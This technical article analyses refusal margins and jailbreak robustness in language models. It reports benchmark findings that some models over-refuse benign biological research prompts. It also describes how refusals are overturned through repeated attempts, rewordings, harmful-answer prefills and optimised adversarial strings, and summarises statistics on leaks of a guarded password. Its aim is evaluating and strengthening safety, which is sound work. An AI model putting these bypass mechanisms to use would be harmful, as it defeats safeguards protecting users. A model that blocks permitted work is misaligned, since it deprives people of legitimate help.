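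| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 8 |
| Median size of a shift | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Chance of reversal, 1 attempt | 0.003% | 0.76% |
| Chance of reversal, 100 attempts | 0.3% | 54% |
| Chance of reversal, 1,000 attempts | 3% | 99.95% |

B has twice A's margin, but a single attempt is about 240 times as likely to reverse B's refusal as A's. B would need a margin of about 126 to lower that chance to A's level. Doubling B's margin from 8 to 16 would only cut the chance of reversal to about a quarter, whereas doubling A's from 4 to 8 would cut it by a factor of around 50 billion.

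Measuring sensitivity from a few rewordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the typical shifts are almost the same size. A's margin is 5.9 times its median shift and B's is 9.8 times, so B would still look safer. An evaluator needs to know how often the very large shifts occur, which takes many attempts or some assumption about the shape of the tail. (A real attacker who learned from each failure would also do better than these independent attempts.)

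### Do wide margins and large shifts go together?

A larger margin may not make a refusal harder to overturn. Within each model family that Li and Liu tested, larger models had wider refusal gaps, but the effects of single added tokens also had heavier tails, which compensated for the wider gaps. This evidence is only suggestive because the effects are predicted scores, not direct measurements.

Adversarial tests overturned 95% of refusals in a small model with a median margin of 1.5, and 91% in another with a median margin of 12.7. Refusals were therefore only slightly harder to overturn in the model with the much larger margin. But two models are too few to show whether margin and resistance are correlated, since any two points lie on a straight line. Both rates are also close to 100%, so weaker tests might have shown a larger difference.

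Ordinary rewordings can also produce very large shifts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated the probability that each version would get a harmful reply. The table converts their figures for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, into log-odds against a harmful reply:

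| Model | Request as written | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 13.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 0.2 |

Llama has the largest margin on the original wording, 7.4 above Qwen's, but its margin also falls the most. On each model's worst rewording, Llama's margin is only 0.7 above Qwen's and is below Phi-4's. The falls range from about 8 to 15, which is larger than most of the differences between models in the first column.

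These log-odds refer to a judge's verdict on whole replies, so they aren't first-token margins, and one request can't establish a general pattern. The smallest probabilities are also uncertain. Angell and colleagues estimated them by sampling replies from a version of the model that they had made less safe, then reweighting them to match the original model. This agreed well with direct sampling for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but the starting probability for Llama is about 1 in 8 million, which is far too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm. Direct sampling supported the estimates for the worst rewordings, which are easier to check.

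Refusal rates can be high while many individual refusals are fragile. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports more than 3,200 runs in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o received slightly altered versions of requests they had refused. Both models still refused over 94% of the time, but about a third of the original requests got through at least once. Requests for text such as ransom notes got through much more often than requests for working malware, which never did.

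*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that handle images as well as text, found that models with higher refusal rates tended to be less stable under small changes. GPT-4.1's rates of refusing and answering varied by more than 0.25, while those of the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 0.05 on average. However, most of the changes made models refuse more, so this instability is not evidence that the refusals were easy to overturn.

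### Prompts that averages hide

A summary of many margins can be misleading even if nobody alters a prompt. Suppose model E has a margin of 10 on each of 1,000 harmful prompts, while model F has a margin of 14 on 990 of them and 2 on the other 10. F has the higher median (14 against 10) and mean (13.9 against 10), even though 10 of its margins are smaller than any of E's. Counting the positive margins doesn't distinguish the models either, because every margin is positive.

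If each model had only one refusing and one complying token and sampled at a temperature of 1, then in one pass through the prompts E would produce an average of 0.05 complying openings and F would produce 1.2, about 26 times as many. Almost all of F's would come from the 10 prompts with small margins.

Repeated sampling can reveal harmful replies that a test of a single reply would miss. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply under greedy decoding, and the percentage that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1.

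| Model | Greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were tied under greedy decoding. With a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

Errors by the judge could account for some of these figures. If a judge wrongly labelled 1 harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would seem to get a harmful reply within 10,000 samples. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. If it was equally accurate on the other models' replies, these errors could explain at most about 18 percentage points of each figure, and most of the differences would remain.

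### Why repeated attempts give uneven results

If independent attempts on a prompt all have the same chance of success, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. This need not hold for the average over many prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B models. Failure became exponentially less likely on each prompt, but for most of the models the average failure rate over all the prompts followed a power law, so it fell much more slowly.

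This happens because success rates differ enormously between prompts. The easy prompts soon succeed, leaving a group with tiny success rates that need a very large number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of single-attempt success rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). Llama 3 8B was the exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of highly resistant prompts to slow the average.

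*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this variation to predict the results of many attempts from a few. It fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the prompts' success rates. With parameters α and β, the expected share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

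where B is the Beta function. Suppose that attempts succeed 1% of the time on average. If every prompt has a success rate of exactly 1%, then 100 attempts break 63% of prompts, and breaking 90% takes about 230 attempts. If the rates instead follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average is still 1%, but half the prompts have rates below about 0.5%. Then 100 attempts break only 43% of prompts, and breaking 90% takes about 4,900.

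Two models could therefore have the same attack success rate after one attempt and very different rates after a hundred. If an attacker keeps trying every request, the most resistant prompts determine how much the model still refuses. If many users each try once, the least resistant prompts determine how soon the first failure occurs. A mean or median margin doesn't show how resistant either group of prompts is.

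Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise partly because people who build benchmarks choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. The same model might show a different pattern on requests from real users.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can test thousands of prompts before release, but users will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the worst case in a large set of prompts from a much smaller one. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a sampled reply shows some unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

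ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For a rare behaviour, −ln p nearly equals the log-odds against it, so the score rises as a prompt gets closer to failure. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose that the lowest value of −ln p is 8 among 100 prompts and 4 among 1,000. The value halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so extending the line gives 2 among 10,000 and 1 among 100,000. The probability for the worst prompt rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, then 14%, then 37%. A developer who tested only 100 prompts would probably see no failures.

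The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a target output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Typical errors were a factor of about 50, and 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. These errors are large, but the probabilities were often tiny because the target was usually one exact sentence.

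They also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which means extrapolating from the mean and standard deviation. This method was typically off by a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. This is direct evidence that average behaviour is a poor guide to the worst prompts, even when the standard deviation is also known.

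Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted how many sampled replies contained a key term for the substance, rather than using one exact sentence. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

These forecasts all assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

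They identify two causes. The scores may have a heavier tail than the straight line assumes, or the test set may lack a rare type of prompt that users will later send. They illustrate the second cause with an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 would usually contain none, while a later set of 891 would usually contain at least one. No analysis of the 44 ordinary prompts could reliably show how the model responds to the optimised ones.

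Other methods can err in the opposite direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers outputs with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, attributes overestimates of rare events to heavy-tailed values inside the network. Angell and colleagues were more successful at forecasting the worst case among 7,725 rewordings from 30% of them. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the test set probably included every type of request.

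Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They note that safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the tail, so the forecast can still be too low. They therefore trained the model directly to make the forecast accurate, which cut the squared error on the password task by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest risk. But their score covers only the first token of a reply. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model without this training, 388 leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first token.

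## How much of a model's safety does the first refusal token represent?

A refusal margin, like Schwarzer and Niekum's risk score, is based on only the first token, so it describes how a reply is likely to open. Safety also depends on what the rest of the reply says and, in a deployed product, on what reaches the user.

Let p(t) be the probability that a reply opens with token t, and r(t) the probability that a reply with that opening turns out to be a refusal. Then

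refusal rate = sum of p(t) × r(t) over every token t

The margin depends only on p(t) for the listed tokens. It predicts refusals well if r(t) is close to 1 for the refusing tokens and close to 0 for the complying ones, and if the model rarely starts with any other token. The first token is a poor guide to the full reply if replies switch between refusing and complying partway through, or if the model starts the same way whether or not it goes on to refuse. Refusal is itself a poor guide to safety if the model can answer part of a request without causing harm. Even a good measure of the model's safety may not reflect the deployed system's safety if other software blocks requests or withholds replies.

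### The best case for the first token

The strongest evidence for the first link is Li and Liu's census, in which three small models began their responses to 92.1% to 98.8% of the AdvBench requests with a listed refusal token. Li and Liu fixed the list before taking the census.

The census covers models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters that reply without reasoning first. It records only the first token, so it doesn't estimate r(t). The list includes "However" and "Instead", which could begin a helpful reply, though they probably don't often do so after a harmful request. Li and Liu say that the margin measures the first-token decision, not the model's safety as a whole.

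In a larger Qwen model, the words that signal refusal come later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which the third token is "sorry" and the seventh is "cannot", "can" or "don". Those positions fit a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", which splits into "I", "'m", "sorry", a comma, "but", "I" and "can". The first token would then be "I", which is ambiguous.

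### How deep safety training goes

Safety training in older models mostly changed the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

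Those openings accounted for much of the models' safety. The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when Qi and colleagues made it start with one of five refusing phrases, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows words like "I cannot".

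Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and base models' token probabilities at each position of a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. They suggest this is because people who write training examples hardly ever begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces few harmful openings for the training to penalise.

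Training had much of its effect on the first token, which is a reason to measure it. But for the same reason, a large margin is weak evidence of how a model behaves if a reply gets past the opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Two models with equal margins could differ greatly in how often they recover from such an opening.

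Newer training methods can suppress unsafe answers further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's staged method. The staged method also suppressed the opening tokens more strongly, so a first-token margin would probably reflect some of the improvement, but it couldn't show how far into the reply the improvement lasts.

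A model can also hold information about harm that its first token doesn't reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then examines the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart as the reply gets longer, and the inserted tokens give a much clearer signal than the reply's own words. (Evaluators can also track margins through the whole reply.)

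### First-token choices and written answers

Before researchers applied first-token scores to refusals, many used them to grade multiple-choice tests, taking the most probable option letter as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared that letter with what six models wrote. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

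Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about half of the survey questions, but the first-token method could still assign it an opinion by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. In a separate knowledge test, the model refused every question in the section on moral scenarios, but the first-token method gave it a much better score than its written responses did.

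The first-token method was also sensitive to the prompt. When the instructions included a sample answer of "C", the method gave "C" as the largest Llama's answer about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text.

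These are old models, and the questions weren't harmful requests. The mismatches occurred because the evaluator compared answer letters when the model was about to write "Sure" or a refusal. A refusal margin has the same problem if its lists omit the model's usual openings, but the problem is smaller if the model does begin with "Sorry" or "Sure".

A large logit gap between two first tokens also doesn't prove that the choice between them matters. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin answers to maths problems with less likely tokens. The trained Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. That is a gap of roughly 15 logits, close to gemma-2-2b's median refusal margin of 14.8, yet the model's answers were correct almost equally often with either token. Openings matter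 more for refusals, as Qi and colleagues' base models show, but the evidence for that comes from changing the opening and reading the result, not from the size of the gap.

### Models that reason before replying

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. Their first token usually begins the reasoning, so it may not indicate whether they will refuse.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful requests from two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In the Llama-based model, these two words had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at the first position, which left almost nothing for "I" or "Sorry". Li and Liu's margin would be strongly negative for this model because "Okay" is on their compliance list. That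 would suggest the model almost never refuses, although a safety classifier judged only 35% of its replies to AdvBench to be unsafe.

The first token still affects what follows, even though the outcome is hard to predict from the token the model normally picks. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with "Safety", harmful replies on another test set fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the Qwen-based one.

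Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which a model's refusal or compliance is settled. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, sampled five chains of thought for each request, and then sampled five final answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain varied much less than answers that shared only a request, so the outcome wasn't settled before the reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was complete.

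Yamaguchi and colleagues then focused on requests where different chains led to different outcomes. In the same Llama-based model that Yang and colleagues studied, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, they tried five first sentences, all beginning "Okay, so". One said that someone was asking how to commit the crime, and all 15 continuations refused. Another treated the question as the model's own, and the continuations averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The first token was the same in both cases. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually over the course of the reasoning. The two models differ in both size and training, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

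An evaluator could instead measure the margin at the first token of the final answer. This is closer to the decision, but the margin then depends on which chain of reasoning the model wrote. Suppose the answer has only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliance, and 90% of the model's chains lead to a margin of 6 while the other 10% lead to a margin of −6. The average margin is 4.8, which would imply a refusal rate of 99.2%. The actual rate is 89.8%, because one chain in ten nearly always leads to compliance. To estimate the refusal rate, the evaluator has to convert each margin to a probability before averaging.

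Signs of refusal during the reasoning can be misleading too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a classifier trained on models' internal states to score, at each token, how likely they are to refuse. The score drops sharply as the reasoning ends in reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests, but drops little or not at all in safer ones, such as Qwen3-thinking. A score taken midway through the reasoning would therefore overstate how likely some of the less safe models are to refuse.

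### Safe answers that aren't refusals

Even a perfect prediction of refusals would miss some safe behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI described safe completions, a training approach that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of training it to choose between complying fully and refusing. If someone asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, such a model might explain which products to keep apart and what to do after exposure. That reply could easily begin with "Here". The model's refusal margin would be small or negative by design, and a model that refused outright would seem more strongly aligned by this measure.

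Some recent models often give partial answers. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test by Weidener and colleagues (unrelated to the question-answering test of the same name described earlier), sorts replies to biological research prompts into five kinds, from full compliance to direct refusal. On its riskiest main group of prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview complied fully 16.2% of the time, complied partially 64.3%, and refused directly 6.4%. All four Claude models in the test refused directly every time.

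Gemini's partial answers aren't necessarily all safe. Weidener and colleagues note that a partial answer could be anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information, and they haven't yet analysed the content in enough detail to distinguish between them. A model could have a small refusal margin in either case.

### Refusals made outside the model

A company can also place filters around a model. One filter may block a request before the model receives it, and another may read the finished reply and withhold it. If the filters act independently of each other,

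chance of harm reaching the user = chance the request gets through × chance the model gives a harmful reply × chance the reply gets through

Suppose model A has a refusal margin of 2 and model B has a margin of 5. Each model has only two possible openings, one refusing and one complying, and the complying one always leads to a harmful reply. At a temperature of 1, A gives a harmful reply 11.9% of the time and B does so 0.67% of the time. If A runs behind two filters that each stop 90% of the harmful replies reaching them, about 0.12% of requests to A cause harm. B without filters is then over five times as likely as A to cause harm, despite its larger margin.

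Real filters can have effects of this size. Li and Liu added Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads replies, to 13 models under adversarial testing. The average success rate of their strongest set of tests fell from 76.9% to 17.5%. The filter didn't alter the models' logits, so each model's refusal margin on any given prompt was the same with and without it.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. *RefusalBench* includes 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and ran each one five times per model. The four Claude models refused in all 300 runs combined, and every refusal was a notice that the service had filtered the content. Even if Anthropic published a first-token margin, it might not explain any of those refusals.

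After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of refusal on the main prompts were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others. This estimate is imprecise because there are only four Claude models, and accounting for that gives a range of 5.7 to 78. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than to the models' weights specifically. They support this by noting that 99.8% of the Claude refusals were recorded with the same reason, safety policy. But their rules automatically assigned that reason to some filtered replies, so the figure may partly reflect the rules.

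### Why refusal rates can misrank models

*RefusalBench* also shows that an accurate count of refusals can be a poor guide to safety. Its 141 main prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task but with different targets. One is a benign human protein, one is a borderline target such as a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one is a "dual-use" target such as a regulated toxin. Nineteen models answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and three other language models judged the replies.

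Weidener and colleagues score discrimination with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero. The table gives refusal rates in percent for seven of the models:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All main prompts | J | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
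| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 0.038 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 90.9 | 0.234 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 75.0 | 0.667 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 0.298 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 0.787 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 0.132 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 1.3 |

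Kimi refused most often but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use targets. Grok had the best J of all 19 models but ranked seventh by refusal rate. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but J fell by 65%. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals were all in the other two groups, mostly on benign prompts.

J also has a weakness, because it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts describe legitimate research, and no independent experts judged which of them deserved refusal. Replacing them with the 15 control prompts raises Gemini's J from 0.132 to 0.922 and moves it to second place, behind Grok at 0.970. Gemini may therefore recognise obvious danger well and still help with research on dangerous targets, which some developers would consider the right policy. Kimi does badly with either set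 of prompts because it refuses so many benign requests.

### The first token as an early signal

For one model under a fixed policy, the first token can still be an informative signal. It also takes less compute to generate than a full refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2 that is 325 tokens long.

The first-token refusal margin can also help detect damage to a model's safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to its weights, the share of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens had changed the most. They also found that limiting how much those early probabilities could change helped the model stay safe during further training. So a developer who computed margins on the same few hundred prompts after each round of training would have a good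 chance of noticing this kind of damage early.

A developer would need to read full replies to confirm that the model's openings predict its refusals, and to check again after any change to the policy, the chat format or the way the model reasons. For example, a switch to safe completions could lower every margin without making the model less safe. A steady margin is less informative than a falling one, because further training could make the later part of a reply less safe while leaving the opening unchanged.

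## Can margins be put on a common scale?

Comparing the margins of models from two developers first requires a way to convert them to a common scale. One model's margins may all be a multiple of the other's, as with models A and B in the temperature example, or they may be off by a constant. The table lists four possible repairs, with m as the refusal margin:

| Repair | Formula | Differences it removes |
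|---|---|---|
| Logit spread | m / (standard deviation of all logits at that position) | A scale factor, even one that varies by prompt |
| Ratio of logit gaps | (highest − second) / (highest − third) | A scale factor, even one that varies by prompt |
| Ranks | Chance that a harmful prompt has a larger margin than a harmless one | Any distortion that keeps a model's prompts in the same order |
| Two anchors | (m − first anchor) / (second anchor − first anchor) | A constant and a scale factor, if both are the same on every prompt |

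The spread, the gap to the third token and the distance between anchors each serve as a unit. Using one to compare two models assumes that it represents the same amount in both. Ranks need no unit, but they discard the size of the margins.

### Using other logits as the unit

Nearly all the tokens that determine the spread of a model's logits have nothing to do with refusing or complying. Suppose two models each give "Sorry" a logit of 14 and "Sure" a logit of 12. The logits of the other 100,000 tokens are normally distributed with mean −10 in both models, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. At a temperature of 1, the first model opens with "Sorry" 88% of the time and the second 87%. Dividing each model's margin of 2 by its standard deviation gives scaled margins of 1.0 and 0.5.

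An evaluator could instead scale a model's margins by their spread across prompts. The usual method is a z-score, which subtracts the model's mean margin and divides by the standard deviation. Every model then has a mean of zero, so z-scores can't show that one model leans towards refusal more than another. They are more useful for pooling data. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* tests how well scores from several models separate successful attempts to get past a refusal from failed ones. Converting to z-scores within each model raised the AUROC of the average margin over a reply only from 0.787 to 0.806. For a score that used the refusal tokens alone, it rose from 0.622 to 0.718. The refusal-only score probably gained more because it had no compliance logits to cancel shifts that affect both refusal and compliance tokens.

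Researchers who attack image classifiers ran into the scale problem earlier. A standard attack changes an image's pixels in whichever direction raises the cross-entropy loss fastest. If the classifier gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the loss is almost flat and the computer rounds its slope to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided the logits of a classifier with this problem by 10, 100 and 1,000. This made the attack far more effective without changing which class came first, which shows that the classifier had looked robust largely because its logits were large.

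Croce and Hein's remedy was a new objective for the attack to maximise, the difference of logits ratio. For a correctly classified image with highest logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a positive factor applied to every logit cancels in the ratio. The ratio is always between −1 and 0. On individual models, attacks that used the plain margin were up to 21% worse than attacks that used the ratio, and never more than 5% better.

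The ratio could also score a refusal if its sign were flipped. If "Sorry" has a logit of 14, "Sure" 12 and the third token 8, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. But if another model has two tokens for "Sure", with and without a leading space, and gives "Sorry" a logit of 14 and both "Sure" tokens 12, the score is 2/2, or 1, which is the maximum. The score would still be 1 if "Sorry" led both tokens by only 0.1. Croce and Hein designed the ratio to guide attacks on one classifier at a time, so they didn't need its scores to be comparable between models.

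### Ranking prompts by margin

AUROC uses only the order of a model's margins:

AUROC = P(harmful margin > harmless margin) + ½ × P(tie)

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's margins, so it doesn't change when the same increasing function is applied to all of them, whether that function adds a constant, rescales the margins or distorts them along a curve. Comparing two models by AUROC assumes that both receive the same prompts and that the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are correct.

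Two models can have the same high AUROC but refuse at very different rates. Suppose model G's margins are between 8 and 12 on harmful prompts and between 2 and 6 on harmless ones, while model H's are between −6 and −2 on harmful prompts and between −12 and −8 on harmless ones. Both models have an AUROC of 1. If all their openings are on the two lists, under greedy decoding G opens every reply with a refusal and H never does. AUROC is a sound way to compare how well two models' margins separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it can't be used to determine which model refuses more.

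### Temporal Logit Observability

Two-anchor rescaling works like the Celsius scale, which sets the freezing point of water to 0 and the boiling point to 100. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, published in May 2026, applies the idea to refusals in a method called Temporal Logit Observability. The paper's premise is that raw scores can't be compared across models, because a positive score doesn't mean the same thing for Qwen as it does for Llama.

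The score is the average of the ten highest compliance logits minus the average of the ten highest refusal logits. This reverses the sign of a refusal margin, so positive values favour compliance. The method records the score just before the reply begins and at every token of the reply, giving a starting score and an average over the reply.

The experiment covered four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. It used three types of attack: conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, automatically optimised strings added to the prompt, and fictional scenarios. Each of the 12 combinations had 60 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones in the same format. Llama Guard 3 judged which attempts succeeded. For each combination,

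relative position = (successful − harmful) / (benign − harmful)

Here "successful" is the mean score over the attempts that succeeded, "harmful" is the mean over all 60 harmful prompts, and "benign" is the mean over the harmless ones. A value of 0 means successful attempts score like the average harmful prompt, and 1 means they score like the average harmless prompt.

To see what this removes, suppose that every score s in one combination becomes a × s + b, where a is positive. Each mean changes in the same way, so the new relative position is

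[(a × successful + b) − (a × harmful + b)] / [(a × benign + b) − (a × harmful + b)]

= [a × (successful − harmful)] / [a × (benign − harmful)]

= (successful − harmful) / (benign − harmful)

The constant b cancels in each subtraction and a cancels in the division, so the relative position is unchanged. This holds for any nonzero a. Setting a to −1 shows that the reversed sign convention does not change relative position, although anyone reading the raw scores has to allow for it.

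The fictional scenarios show how much the rescaling can change. They succeeded at similar rates against Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the mean starting score on harmful prompts was 4.43 for Llama and 7.86 for Qwen. The scores on harmless prompts were 6.50 and 12.52. After rescaling, Llama's position was 0.35 at the start and 0.84 over the reply, while Qwen's was 0.14 and 0.31. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* concludes that models with nearly equal success rates can fail in different ways. The evidence for this is uneven, because successful attempts differed reliably from the average harmful prompt in seven of the 12 combinations, none involving Qwen, although the paper's text says they span all four models.

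### How success rates change the position

The harmful anchor includes the successful attempts, so relative position depends on how many there are. If a share r of the attempts succeed,

harmful = r × successful + (1 − r) × failed

successful − harmful = (1 − r) × (successful − failed)

Suppose failed attempts score 0, successful ones 4 and harmless prompts 8. With a success rate of 5%, the relative position is 3.8/7.8, or 0.49. With a success rate of 80%, it falls to 0.8/4.8, or 0.17, although the three scores are unchanged. The paper treats this shrinkage as deliberate, because relative position is meant to add information when success rates are middling. It also describes 1 − r, where r is the success rate, as a bound on relative position, but that factor applies only to the numerator. For the optimised strings, which succeeded 8.3% of the time on Llama, the bound would be 0.92, but the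 relative position over the reply was 3.80.

The position is also unstable when the anchors are close together. For Mistral in the fictional scenarios, the starting scores on harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.06, and using failed attempts alone as the harmful anchor moved the position from −0.18 to −3.10. The anchors can also be in the wrong order. With the optimised strings and scores averaged over the reply, Mistral and Qwen leaned further towards compliance on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so a higher relative position in those cases means a stronger lean towards refusal.

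### Does the method make models comparable?

The underlying score contains information about refusals. Averaged over the first five tokens, it separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.771 across all 720 harmful prompts. Within single combinations of model and attack, the AUROC averaged 0.717, ranging from 0.52 for Qwen in the multi-turn conversations to 0.96 for Llama with the optimised strings. A simple check for refusal keywords reached 0.748 across all the prompts, so the logit score was only slightly better, though it needed just the first five tokens.

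The paper's other result is that the score moved as expected with each model's internal refusal direction in 10 of the 12 combinations. The paper calculates this direction from the difference between a model's average activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) on harmful and harmless prompts. The average correlations were between 0.70 and 0.79 in size for Llama, but some of the others counted in the 10 were as weak as 0.14, and two of Qwen's three had the wrong sign.

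Both results use the raw score, so they don't test whether equal relative positions mean the same thing in two models. The paper's most practical result uses only the sign of the score, not its relative position. A rule that stops any reply whose score hasn't turned towards refusal within five tokens cut the overall success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. The rule had no false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, but it stopped replies to 46% of the harmless prompts written in an attack format, and it didn't reduce the success of multi-turn attacks against any model.

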